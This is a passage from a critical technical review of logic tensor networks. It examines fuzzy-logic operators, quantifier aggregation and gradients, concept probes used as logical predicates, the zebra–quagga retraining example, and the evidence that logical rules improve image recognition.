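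Ordinary training from labels is a special case. To teach a network one class $A$, Badreddine and colleagues use two formulas: $A$ is true of all the positive examples, and $A$ is false of all the negative ones. They minimise 1 minus the satisfaction of these formulas. High accuracy doesn't require high satisfaction. A network that gave 0.6 to every positive example and 0.4 to every negative one would classify them all correctly at a cut-off of 0.5, but each formula would have a truth value of only 0.6.

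### Fuzzy versions of "and", "or" and "if"

Classical logic defines "and" for true and false, but not for truth values such as 0.9 and 0.3. Fuzzy logic extends the definition to these values in several ways. Donadello and colleagues used an extension named after the logician Jan Lukasiewicz, and Badreddine and colleagues chose one based on multiplication. In the table, $a = 0.9$ is the truth value of $\mathrm{Cat}(b)$, and $c = 0.3$ is the truth value of $\mathrm{HasTail}(b)$, short for "some tail is part of $b$".

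| Connective | Lukasiewicz | Result | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not $a$ | $1-a$ | 0.10 | $1-a$ | 0.10 |
| $a$ and $c$ | $\max(0,\ a+c-1)$ | 0.20 | $ac$ | 0.27 |
| $a$ or $c$ | $\min(1,\ a+c)$ | 1.00 | $a+c-ac$ | 0.93 |
| if $a$, then $c$ | $\min(1,\ 1-a+c)$ | 0.40 | $1-a+ac$ | 0.37 |

The rule "if $b$ is a cat, then $b$ has a tail" has a truth value of 0.40 in the first system and 0.37 in the second. Both values are low because the network gives a high truth value to "$b$ is a cat" and a low one to "$b$ has a tail". If every truth value is 0 or 1, both systems agree with classical logic.

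For truth values between 0 and 1, neither system keeps all the classical laws. "If $b$ is a cat, then $b$ is a cat" should be completely true, and it is with Lukasiewicz's connectives. With the product connectives, if "$b$ is a cat" has a truth value of 0.5, the implication is only true to 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Both systems also make "$b$ is a cat and $b$ is a cat" less true than "$b$ is a cat". If the single claim has a truth value of 0.90, the conjunction gets 0.80 with Lukasiewicz's connectives and 0.81 with the product connectives. Multiplying the truth values treats them like probabilities of independent events, but the two claims are the same.

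The meaning of a truth value of 0.9 is also unclear. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez describe it as confidence that the claim is true. Fuzzy logic more often deals with vague words such as "tall", which can apply to a person to some degree even when their exact height is known. Being a cat is rarely a matter of degree, so confidence is the natural reading for images, but training doesn't guarantee that a network is right 90% of the time when it outputs 0.9.

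### "For all" and the tailless cat

Suppose the knowledge base contains three cats, and the rule "if it is a cat, then it has a tail" has truth values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for them. The third may be a tailless Manx, or its tail may be hidden. How true is it that all cats have tails?

The original LTN took the minimum, 0.1, which is closest to classical logic. Donadello and colleagues rejected this because a single exception makes the whole rule false. It also distorts the training. Only the worst case affects a minimum, so the program could raise the truth of the rule only by crediting the Manx with a tail or by denying that it is a cat. Both are mistakes, and meanwhile the rule would have no influence on any other cat. They wanted a rule to become truer as more examples satisfy it, so that it means "normally, cats have tails". They therefore replaced the minimum with a mean:

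$$\mathrm{mean}_p(x_1,\dots,x_d) = \Bigl(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and with $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which they used in the experiments. (With $p = 2$ it is the quadratic mean, although a footnote in the paper calls it the geometric mean.)

Badreddine and colleagues average the errors instead, meaning the distances from 1:

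$$\mathrm{pME}(x_1,\dots,x_d) = 1 - \Bigl(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (1-x_i)^{p}\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

For the three cats and $p = 2$, the errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Their squares average 0.287, and the square root of that is 0.54, so the rule's truth value is $1 - 0.54 = 0.46$. The last column of the table gives the result for 99 cats with a truth value of 1 and one with a truth value of 0.01.

| Meaning of "for all" | 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 | 99 cats at 1, one at 0.01 |
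|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| p-mean-error, $p = 2$ | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary average | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The harmonic mean is a poor choice for tolerating exceptions. If the rule has a truth value of 0.01 for one cat in a hundred and 1 for the rest, its overall truth value drops to about 0.50. If the exception's value were 0.001, the overall value would be only 0.09. The p-mean-error tolerates the same exception much better. The table also shows that a reported satisfaction is hard to interpret without knowing which operators were used, since the same three cats can give the rule a truth value anywhere from 0.10 to 0.60.

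A larger $p$ makes the p-mean-error stricter. With $p = 10$, the three cats give 0.19, close to the minimum. Badreddine and colleagues suggest using a high $p$ for rules with few exceptions and a low $p$ for loose tendencies. In *Boosting zero-shot learning through neuro-symbolic integration*, Manigrasso, Lamberti and Morra (2026) increased $p$ during training, starting at 2 and adding 2 every four rounds, so that the rules were lenient while the network was still making many mistakes.

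Manigrasso and colleagues also write some exceptions into the knowledge base. They describe each class by a list of attributes, and for one rule the program randomly hides 15 of the less typical ones. The rule requires at least one image in each class to match the shortened description. The network can then accept a photograph of a bird from the front with its tail hidden. A person can read this exception in the knowledge base, whereas a lenient average treats a tailless Manx cat, a hidden tail and a wrong label in the same way.

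### "There is"

In classical logic, "there is a tail" means the same as "not everything is a non-tail". An LTN that uses the ordinary average for "for all" can't define "there is" in this way, because "there is a tail" would then have the same truth value as "everything is a tail". For example, if three boxes are tails to degrees 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, "everything is a tail" is true to degree 0.6, their average. The boxes are non-tails to degrees 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, which average 0.4, so "there is a tail" is also true to degree 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

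Donadello and colleagues avoid the problem with Skolem functions, an old device from logic. They replace "there is some $y$" with a function $f$ that is supposed to find the $y$:

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\mathrm{Cat}(x) \to \mathrm{Tail}(f(x)) \land \mathrm{partOf}(f(x),x)\bigr)$$

The function takes the vector of a cat and returns the vector of its tail. It has the form $M\mathbf{v} + N$, where training sets the weights in $M$ and $N$. The result can be any vector of the right length and doesn't have to belong to a box in the photograph, so an LTN could satisfy this rule by learning to produce a vector for a tail that isn't visible there.

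Badreddine and colleagues consider only actual objects and use $\mathrm{mean}_p$ with $p$ of at least 1, which approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. A small $p$ gives too low a truth value when few objects match. If a photograph has five boxes and only one contains the cat's tail, with truth values of 0.9, 0, 0, 0 and 0, then "there is a tail" has a truth value of 0.40 with $p = 2$ and 0.77 with $p = 10$.

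They also added guarded quantifiers, which restrict a rule to the objects that meet some condition. "All cats have tails" and "for everything, if it is a cat, it has a tail" are equivalent in classical logic, but not when truth values are averaged. In an album of three cats and 97 lamps, the second version is fully true of every lamp, so even if it were completely false of all three cats, the ordinary average would be 0.97. A guard leaves out the lamps, so the average is 0. The program must select the objects before it evaluates the rule, and the guard isn't trainable. A guard can therefore use known facts, such as labels or distances, but it can't train the network to recognize cats.

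### Operators that stop the learning

An operator can be a reasonable extension of logic and still be useless for training. The program learns from gradients, which measure how much the satisfaction would change if a truth value changed slightly. Where an operator is flat, the gradient is zero, so the program learns nothing.

Lukasiewicz's "and" is flat over most of its range when it joins many claims. For $n$ truth values, it is

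$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - (n-1)\Bigr)$$

Ten formulas that are each true to degree 0.9 add up to 9, and 9 − 9 = 0, so a knowledge base in which every formula is nearly true counts as completely false. If each formula is true to degree 0.89, the sum is 8.9. Raising one of them to 0.95 increases the sum only to 8.96, which is still below 9, so the result remains 0. The product of ten values of 0.9 is about 0.35, and raising any of them increases it.

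The 2017 definition of learning would have this problem if it were applied literally with Lukasiewicz's "and". Donadello and colleagues instead combined truth values with the harmonic mean, which rises whenever any of the values does, so their networks could still learn.

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, studied the gradients of a large collection of operators and found many of them, including some of the best known, highly unsuitable for learning. They use the example of a photograph with two objects and the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest:

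$$\forall x \forall y\,(\mathrm{chair}(x) \land \mathrm{partOf}(y,x) \to \mathrm{cushion}(y) \lor \mathrm{armRest}(y))$$

The network gives a truth value of 0.9 to the claim that the first object is a chair and 0.95 to the claim that the second is part of it. It gives 0.5 to the claim that the second object is a cushion and 0.1 to the claim that it is an armrest. A person who knew the rule would probably raise the value for the cushion. The next table shows the gradient for each of the four claims under three systems, calculated from the systems' definitions. Gödel's system uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". A positive gradient means that training will raise the claim's truth value.

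| | Gödel | Lukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the rule | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| cushion | +1 | +1 | +0.77 |
| armRest | 0 | +1 | +0.43 |
| chair | 0 | −1 | −0.43 |
| partOf | 0 | −1 | −0.41 |

Gödel's operators make the same adjustment a person would here, but they always adjust only one claim. If a rule covers a thousand objects and "for all" is computed as a minimum, the network learns nothing from 999 of them in that step. Lukasiewicz's operators adjust all four claims equally, however doubtful each one is. The product operators also adjust all four, but they adjust the claim about the cushion most.

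The negative numbers point to a less obvious difficulty, which is that a network can satisfy "if cat, then tail" by deciding that there is no cat as well as by finding a tail. With the product version, the gradient for HasTail is $a$, the truth value of Cat, and the gradient for "not a cat" is $1-c$, where $c$ is the truth value of HasTail. Suppose a box has 0.1 for Cat and 0.2 for HasTail. The push towards a tail is then 0.1, and the push away from "cat" is 0.8. The push away from "cat" is harmless if the box shows a lamp, but it makes the error worse if the box shows a cat that the network has failed to recognise. Because most objects in most photographs aren't cats, the network mostly learns from the rule what not to call a cat.

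*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) proves that every implication built from "not $a$, or $c$" treats "if cat, then tail" and "if no tail, then no cat" symmetrically. The person who writes the rule therefore cannot swap one form for the other to choose which half the network should correct.

Van Krieken and colleagues designed a new family, sigmoidal implications, to reduce the imbalance. In their experiments, the combinations that improved learning most mixed operators from different systems and no longer obeyed the usual logical laws. This weakens the claim that an LTN reasons while it learns, because the best way to train on logical formulas may be to compute something that is only loosely a logic. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) reaches similar conclusions and recommends computing "for all" either as the sum of the logarithms of the truth values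 or as 1 minus the root-mean-square error (the p-mean-error with $p = 2$).

The flat regions do the most harm in tasks where the rules provide nearly all the learning signal. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) confirms that Gödel's and Lukasiewicz's operators can lose this signal and that the product generally does best among the fuzzy options. It also reports that the problem largely disappears when the rules are an extra term in the loss and the network's own predictions still provide a signal.

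### Repairs and the move to logarithms

The product operators also have gradient problems. The gradient of $ab$ is zero when $a$ and $b$ are both 0, and the gradient of a long product becomes very small when several factors are close to 0. The gradient of the p-mean-error can instead become enormous when all the truth values approach 1. Badreddine and colleagues keep the values away from 0 or 1 by changing each $a$ to $(1-\epsilon)a + \epsilon$ or to $(1-\epsilon)a$, respectively, for a tiny $\epsilon$. "$a$ and true" then no longer equals $a$ exactly, but the user can make the error as small as they like.

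Another repair is to compute the gradient separately from the truth value. *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) does this for claims about time intervals, whose truth value can be flat at 0 when one interval lies entirely outside another. The program returns the exact truth value but computes the gradient from a smoothed curve that is never flat, so training can still move the intervals closer together.

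In *logLTN*, Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023) replaced truth values with their logarithms throughout the system. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so "and" becomes addition, and a conjunction of thousands of formulas no longer shrinks to a number too small for the computer to store. Earlier work had used logarithms only for "for all" at the outermost level, which ruled out formulas such as "everything is a cat or everything is a dog". Using them throughout removes that restriction but requires three further changes.

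The first concerns "for all". A sum of logarithms gives more weight to rules that cover more objects. One test sorts 801 cancer samples into five clusters under the rules that every sample belongs to some cluster and that every cluster contains some sample. With sums, the first rule would contribute 801 terms and the second only five, so the second would have little effect on training. They take the mean of the logarithms instead, which gives each rule the same weight. For the three cats, this amounts to the geometric mean of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, or 0.42.

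"Or" and "there is" start from the maximum, which has the same defect as the minimum, since only one object learns from it at a time. The standard smooth substitute adds up exponentials and takes the logarithm, but it can exceed the maximum. For two claims that are both completely true, it can give a truth value of 2. The new version averages the exponentials before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{LME}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\alpha x_i}\Bigr)$$

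Here each $x_i$ is the logarithm of a truth value, and a larger $\alpha$ brings the result closer to the maximum. The result never goes above the maximum, so no truth value can exceed 1.

"Not" is harder to handle than the other connectives because $1-a$ has no simple form in logarithms. The program therefore first rewrites every formula so that "not" applies only to single predicates. For example, it changes "not both a cat and a dog" into "not a cat, or not a dog". These are equivalent in classical logic, but here their truth values can differ. If "cat" and "dog" are each true to 0.5, the original formula is true to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, while the rewritten one, which takes the maximum, is true only to 0.5. Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger prove that, with the product and the maximum, the rewritten formula is never truer than the original, so training that satisfies the rewritten rule satisfies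 the original at least as well.

They report that logLTN beat earlier sets of operators both at sorting the cancer samples and at learning digits from the sums of handwritten numbers, and that each change was necessary for these results. The advantage may not carry over to other tasks. Manigrasso and colleagues trained the same image classifier with both sets of operators and found no consistent benefit from logarithms. A score that combines accuracy on classes with and without training images was 76.61 with the standard operators and 75.08 with logarithms on animals, and 45.00 and 44.43 on scenes. Their knowledge base includes a label for every training image, so the network may depend less on a strong signal from the rules.

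### Rules about order and structure

The LTNs described so far treat their data as a collection of separate objects. That works for boxes in a photograph, but the frames of a video also have an order. A programmer could supply each frame's time as another feature, but the language had no direct way to refer to "the next frame". *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, August 2026) added one in Structural Logic Tensor Networks.

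Their extension gives names to the directions along which data are organised, such as the frames of a video, the positions in a sequence or the nodes of a graph. A formula can then quantify over positions as well as objects, and relations between positions can serve as guards:

$$\forall t, t' \mid \mathrm{next}(t,t') : \bigl(A(x_t) \to A(x_{t'})\bigr)$$

This means that if $A$ is true of one frame, it is also true of the next. For a video with eight frames, $\mathrm{next}$ is an 8 by 8 table in which the entry for a pair of frames is 1 if the second directly follows the first and 0 otherwise. The program uses the table to select the seven pairs the rule applies to.

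Rinaldi and Serafini illustrate the language with videos in which a handwritten digit gradually appears. One predicate expresses whether the digit is complete in a single frame, and another applies to the whole video. Under the rules, the digit is incomplete in the first frame and complete in the last, it stays complete once it is complete, and every complete frame shows the digit named in the video's label. Video labels can thus help train a classifier for single frames without any frame labels. "For all" can also be stricter for frames than for videos, which suits a rule that should hold at every moment but may have exceptions among the videos. If the data have no such structure, the system works exactly like an ordinary LTN.

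## Questioning a trained network in logic

Someone must choose the predicates of a logic tensor network before training it. Most convolutional networks learn only from labelled images and have no predicate for "striped" or "horse-like", even if their hidden layers contain the information. In *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) proposed a way to question such a network in logic. The user trains a concept probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from a layer's activations, and treats its output as a predicate. The user can then ask how true a formula such as "every zebra is striped" is for a set of images. If the user wants a different answer, they can add a rule and retrain the network to satisfy it.

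### Concept activation vectors

The probes come from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), who wanted people to be able to query a trained network about any concept they could illustrate with examples. For "striped", the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. In one test, thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. The program runs both sets through the network, records the activations of one hidden layer as a vector for each image, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets.

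The classifier's boundary is flat, and the concept activation vector $v_C$ is the vector of length 1 at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped examples. This vector can involve every unit in the layer, so the method works even if the network represents "striped" across many units rather than in a single one.

The next step is to find out whether the concept affects an answer. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for image $x$, and $h_k$ is the score that the later layers compute from it for class $k$, the sensitivity is

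$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The sensitivity measures how fast the class score rises when the activations move slightly in the direction of the concept. Suppose a layer has only two activations, the direction for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and the zebra score rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and falls by 0.5 for each unit of the second. The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so a small move towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of a class's images with a positive sensitivity. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have one, the score is 0.9. Only the sign of the sensitivity counts, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra photograph would score 1.

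A linear classifier produces a vector for any two sets of pictures, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. Without this test, "dotted" would have seemed important for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tests TCAV on networks whose reliance on captions could be measured independently. Each training photograph showed a zebra, a cab or a cucumber and had a caption written on it. In some training sets, the captions were often wrong. Testing the networks on photographs without captions showed how much they relied on the captions. TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched these results. Fifty people shown saliency maps instead, which highlight the pixels that most affect an answer,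 identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades an eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and one type of aneurysm had a high TCAV score for the mild grade even though it is a sign of a more severe grade. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for the mild grade, but TCAV has no way to do this.

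### Using probes as predicates

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez start from this problem. They complain that explanation methods reveal faults but offer no way to correct them except unguided retraining, which commonly makes a network forget what it knew before. They keep Kim and colleagues' example sets and linear classifier, but use the classifier's output directly as a truth value. With a sigmoid to keep the output between 0 and 1, the predicate would be

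$$\mathcal{G}(\mathrm{stripe})(x) = \sigma\bigl(w^{\top} f(x) + b\bigr)$$

where training the probe sets $w$ and $b$. The network's own outputs are predicates too, so $\mathrm{zebra}(x)$ is the value it gives to the class "zebra". The fuzzy connectives and the averaging version of "for all" work as in any LTN. Users can therefore ask about combinations, such as animals that are both horse-like and striped, while a TCAV score covers one concept at a time.

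But the new method leaves out the sensitivity, which connected the concept to the network's answer. The truth value of $\forall x\,(\mathrm{zebra}(x) \to \mathrm{stripe}(x))$ doesn't show how important stripes are for the classification, although Wagner and d'Avila Garcez say it does. Suppose a layer has one activation for horse-like shapes with short, upright manes and another for stripes, and the later layers compute the zebra score from the first alone. Zebra photographs activate both, so the formula is almost completely true. Yet the network would give the same answer if the stripe activation were zero, and the sensitivity to an arrow pointing along that activation would be exactly 0.

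A successful probe shows that a concept can be decoded from a layer, but not that later layers use it. A true formula about the probe also shows that the concept and the answer are associated in the images tested. Finding out whether the network relies on a concept, such as stripes, requires changing the activations or the image and seeing whether the answer changes.

### The zebra and the quagga

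Wagner and d'Avila Garcez demonstrated the whole procedure on GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. They trained probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and "equid" (the horse family), using 150 Broden images for each concept and an equal number of negative examples. They then asked whether horse-like, striped things are zebras:

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\mathrm{equid}(x) \land \mathrm{stripe}(x) \to \mathrm{zebra}(x)\bigr)$$

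The answer was 0.98 over 3,000 ImageNet images. They concluded that the network classifies any horse-like object with stripes as a zebra.

Next they showed the network a quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat. The probes detected a striped member of the horse family, and the network classified it as a zebra. (Biologists count the quagga as a subspecies of the plains zebra, so this answer was defensible. The point of the example is that a user may want to draw the line elsewhere.)

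To exclude the quagga, they trained two more probes, one for black and white objects and one for colourful objects, which they treated as mutually exclusive. They then added a rule:

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\mathrm{equid}(x) \land \mathrm{stripe}(x) \land \neg\mathrm{bw}(x) \to \neg\mathrm{zebra}(x)\bigr)$$

Five iterations of retraining raised the rule's satisfaction from 0.09 to 0.94. The quagga's value for "zebra" was then 0.08, and its value for "horse-like and striped" was still 0.97. Training can also satisfy a rule by making its first half false, here if the network no longer detected the stripes, but the 0.97 shows that this didn't happen with this picture.

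The user wrote down a distinction and the network's answer changed accordingly, with no need to collect a large set of labelled quaggas. That is an attraction of the method, but the evidence here is one rule and one reported animal. The paper doesn't say whether the quagga photograph was among the images used for retraining. If it was, the test is even weaker than the one Dong and colleagues used for their corrected captions, which at least used the other half of the video.

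Wagner and d'Avila Garcez also report no results for the other 999 ImageNet classes, or even for ordinary zebras. This is a serious gap, since they themselves associate retraining with forgetting. A network that never answered "zebra" would satisfy the new rule completely. A less extreme failure is also possible, because the black-and-white probe takes its input from a layer that represents the whole photograph, and green grass behind a zebra might lower the probe's output. Retraining with the rule would then teach the network not to classify zebras on grass as zebras. Measuring accuracy on a few hundred ordinary zebra photographs before and after retraining would have shown whether either failure occurred.

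Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, repeat the example with the same figures and no new measurements on images. Their other evidence for retraining with rules comes from data on income, credit risk and reoffending. In the credit example, they required men and women in the same risk class to have the same predicted outcome on average. They report that models retrained with such rules satisfied measures of fairness and were as accurate as the best existing methods. These results support correcting a model with rules, but they don't test concepts read from the hidden layers of an image network.

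### When most images are irrelevant to the question

The value of 0.98 is also hard to interpret because images with nothing horse-like in them make the rule true and raise its average, as the lamps did in the album of cats. If 90% of the images are like this and the rule has a truth value of only 0.2 on the rest, the average is still 0.92.

With the product connectives, a single image gives the truth value $1 - a(1-z)$, where $a$ is the truth value of "horse-like and striped" and $z$ is that of "zebra". ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 3,000 images drawn evenly from them would include about three zebras. Even if the network missed all three, the average would be about 0.999, as long as the probes were accurate and the other images showed no striped horses. A score of 0.98 would then give almost no information about how the network handles zebras. The same score would be impressive if half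 of the images were zebras. Neither paper reports what the 3,000 images showed.

The satisfaction of the quagga rule raises the opposite puzzle, because 0.09 seems too low. The rule's truth value for one image is $1 - az$, where $a$ now also includes "not black and white". For the average to be 0.09, $az$ must average 0.91, so the probes must classify nearly every image as a striped, horse-like animal that isn't black and white, and the network must classify nearly all of them as zebras. Hardly any image in an ordinary ImageNet sample fits that description, so the rule would have been almost completely true before any retraining. Either the 0.09 comes from a special selection of images, perhaps very few, or the calculation used a much stricter "for all" than the ordinary average. In both cases, it isn't safe to compare the 0.09 with the 0.98.

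The same difficulty is known in the philosophy of science as the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a white shoe seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. Wagner's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned* (2022), includes a section on this paradox.

Badreddine and colleagues added guards to LTNs to solve this problem. A guard restricts the average to the relevant images, which gives 0.2 instead of 0.92 in the example with 90% irrelevant images. The number of images selected is also worth reporting, because it shows whether the answer depends on three photographs or three hundred.

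Somebody still has to decide which images are relevant. Asking a question involves no training, so it doesn't matter that a guard can't learn. The program could use one to select every image for which the probes give "horse-like and striped" a value above 0.5, but the answer would then leave out any zebra that the probes missed. Selecting the images by human labels avoids this but requires labeled images. TCAV doesn't have the problem of irrelevant images, because its score covers only images of the class in question.

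### Doctors correcting extracted rules

D'Avila Garcez's group has since tested a similar cycle of extraction, correction and retraining on chest X-rays. The test uses neither probes nor an LTN, so it doesn't show whether the quagga result would hold on a larger scale, but it includes a real expert and more measurements.

In *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network on 400 X-rays to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The network's accuracy was 96.2%. Ngan and colleagues then used ERIC to extract rules from the network's last convolutional layer, treating a unit as true for an image if its total activation was above its average over the training images. The rules used five units, had an accuracy of 94.5%, and agreed with the network on 98.2% of images.

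A separate detector located nine regions of the chest, such as the outline of the heart, so that units could be named after them. A unit was named after a region if the two overlapped closely in at least 70% of the training images, and 99 of the 512 units qualified for use in the corrected rules. A doctor then removed three of the five units in the extracted rules, one that had no clear region and two that responded around the right collarbone. The doctor also added two units for the left and right hilum, where blood vessels and airways enter the lungs. The corrected rules were more plausible and were right on 94.8% of the training images, about one image more than before.

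Finally, the researchers trained a new "student" network to copy the answers of the corrected rules, without using the true labels. They repeated this with single units as teachers.

| What the student learned from | Teacher's accuracy, 400 training images | Student's accuracy, 80 validation images |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's four-unit rules | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| One unit, upper mediastinum (the centre of the upper chest) | 91.8% | 92.5% |
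| One unit, outline of the heart | 89.5% | 91.3% |
| One unit with no specific region | 55.8% | 55.0% |

The student network that learned from the doctor's rules got 75 of the 80 X-rays right (93.8%), and the one that learned from a single unit got 74 (92.5%). The test shows that a network can learn from such rules, but it is too small and too easy to show that the doctor's choice of units made the student better.

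The names also indicate only where a unit is active, not what it detects there. Ngan and colleagues note that the fluid usually appears in the lower lungs. Yet a network limited to the units for the collarbones and the lower outer corners of the lungs classified only 54.8% of images correctly, while the units that worked were around the heart, the upper chest and the hila. They argue that the heart unit tracks a recognised sign, the blurring of the heart's edge by fluid, and its activations correlate with a measure of texture in that region. Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) report in *From explanation to intervention* that removing units without a clinically meaningful interpretation did not affect performance.

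The 2023 student was trained only to copy answers, so nothing in its training made it use the regions the doctor had approved. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Distillation into Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ngan, Phelan and colleagues, 2024) adds a loss that trains the student's units to produce the same activation maps as units selected from one or more teachers. A student with four such units has 14.7 million weights, 56.3% fewer than one of its teachers. The paper reports that the student reproduced the maps closely, but gives two figures for fidelity, 99.3% in the abstract and 96.3% in the introduction.

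## Does logical knowledge improve what is learned from images?

Researchers can give a logic tensor network (LTN) a fact, such as that cats have no wheels, that it might otherwise need many labelled photographs to learn. Donadello and colleagues expect such facts to make up for missing or wrong labels. But a rule enters training only as an extra term in the loss, and extra terms often help regardless of their content because they make it harder for a network to fit accidents of its training images (regularization). Any improvement may therefore not depend on the logic. Dong and colleagues improved their captions without logic, by penalizing wrongly predicted topics. Manigrasso and colleagues, who build LTNs for images, describe the logical part of their classifier as "a soft constraint or regularizer".

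On both views, a network trained with rules can score higher than one trained without them. The views differ on whether a well-chosen ordinary loss would improve the score as much, so a higher score does little to show which view is right unless the rules are the only difference between the two networks.

### Indoor objects and their parts

The 2017 experiment on images used PASCAL-Part, a set of 10,103 photographs with labelled boxes around objects and their parts. Donadello and colleagues merged detailed labels such as "left lower leg" and "left upper leg" into "leg", which left 59 classes of objects and parts. They trained on 80% of the photographs and tested on the rest.

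They trained one LTN only on labels, which gave the class of each box and showed which boxes were parts of which others. A second LTN also had rules about parts and wholes, for example that a tail has no parts. Both received the same 63 numbers per box from the detector, Fast R-CNN.

The scores are areas under a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of boxes labelled "chair" that are chairs, and recall is the share of chairs that the system finds. A looser cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. A system that makes no mistakes scores 1.

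| Task, indoor objects | LTN with rules | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object | 0.800 | 0.756 (Fast R-CNN alone) |
| Finding part-of relations | 0.598 | 0.172 (a handwritten rule) |

Fast R-CNN beat the LTN with rules by 0.05 on animals and 0.037 on vehicles, the other two groups of objects. The LTN's lead in naming indoor objects was slightly smaller than its deficit on animals.

Neither comparison in the table isolates the effect of the logical rules. An LTN is a second classifier on top of the detector, and it could learn to correct the detector's recurring mistakes without any rules. The handwritten rule for part-of relations is not trained on the labelled pairs, so the LTN's advantage over it mostly shows that training on those pairs helps.

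Comparing the two LTNs is fairer. The one with rules did better on both indoor tasks, as the paper's curves show. Donadello and colleagues explain that Fast R-CNN classifies using each class's own score, while an LTN uses all 63 numbers together, which lowers its precision somewhat. The rules made up for this loss. If they are right, some of the rules' benefit came from correcting a weakness that the LTN had introduced.

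They also trained the LTN with rules on half of the indoor data. It scored 0.767 for naming objects and 0.623 for part-of relations. They take this as a sign that rules can replace some of the missing examples, but they give no score for the LTN without rules on the same half, which might have done just as well. The part-of score also rose from 0.598 to 0.623 when they removed data, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

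The test with wrong labels is better because it includes the LTN without rules. Donadello and colleagues gave random new classes to 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the training boxes and reversed the same share of the part-of labels. Both LTNs got worse as the errors increased, but the one with rules declined less, and the gap between them grew. We would expect this if the content of the rules matters, since a rule about the parts of cats counters a wrong label that makes a wheel part of a cat. However, ordinary regularization can also limit the harm from wrong labels, and the experiment did not include an LTN with a different regularizer in place of the rules.

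Fast R-CNN supplied all the LTNs' numerical inputs, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. So the rules changed how the system used the detector's outputs, but not the convolutional network itself.

### Relationships that never appear in training

A system has difficulty recognizing a person riding an elephant if its training photographs only show people riding horses. Donadello and Serafini (2019), in *Compensating Supervision Incompleteness with Prior Knowledge in Semantic Image Interpretation*, tested whether rules help with such new combinations. Their dataset has 4,000 training photographs and 1,000 test photographs, with labels for 100 kinds of object and 70 relations, such as "ride", "wear" and "on". The test photographs include 1,877 labelled relationships that are combinations absent from the training set.

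They wrote rules by hand about what cannot take part in a relation. For example, a dress cannot drive:

$$\forall x \forall y\,(\mathrm{drive}(x,y) \to \neg\mathrm{Dress}(x))$$

They also made two changes unrelated to the rules' content. They added features for pairs of boxes, such as the distance and angle between them, and combined the formulas with a harmonic mean instead of the minimum. They then trained each version ten times with rules and ten times without. The table gives the average recall at 100 for naming the relation between given boxes. Recall at 100 is the share of a photograph's labelled relationships that appear among the system's 100 highest-ranked guesses.

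| How the LTN combines formulas, and its features | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, basic features | 68.06% | 67.83% |
| Minimum, extra features | 69.91% | 69.83% |
| Harmonic mean, basic features | 71.11% | 72.68% |
| Harmonic mean, extra features | 74.71% | 77.16% |

In the last row, the rules added 2.45 percentage points. Single runs varied by about 0.7 points (one standard deviation), and the gain was statistically significant. This is the best evidence so far that adding rules to an otherwise identical LTN improves its results on images. But the new way of combining formulas and the extra features added 6.65 points without any rules. When formulas were combined by taking the minimum, the rules made no difference, presumably because only the least satisfied formula affects each training step.

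The rules also helped less when the system had to find the objects itself. Only recall at 50 improved significantly, from 10.01% without rules to 10.47% with them. Recall at 100 was 14.65% without rules and 14.43% with them.

It is worth working out what the rule about dresses does during training. With Lukasiewicz's connectives, its truth value for a pair of boxes is

$$\min\bigl(1,\ 1 - \mathrm{drive}(x,y) + 1 - \mathrm{Dress}(x)\bigr)$$

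The LTN takes the predicate Dress from the detector's top class for the box instead of learning it, so Dress is always 1 or 0. If Dress is 0, the rule's truth value is 1 and the rule has no effect. If Dress is 1, the rule's truth value is $1 - \mathrm{drive}(x,y)$, the same as that of the label "not driving".

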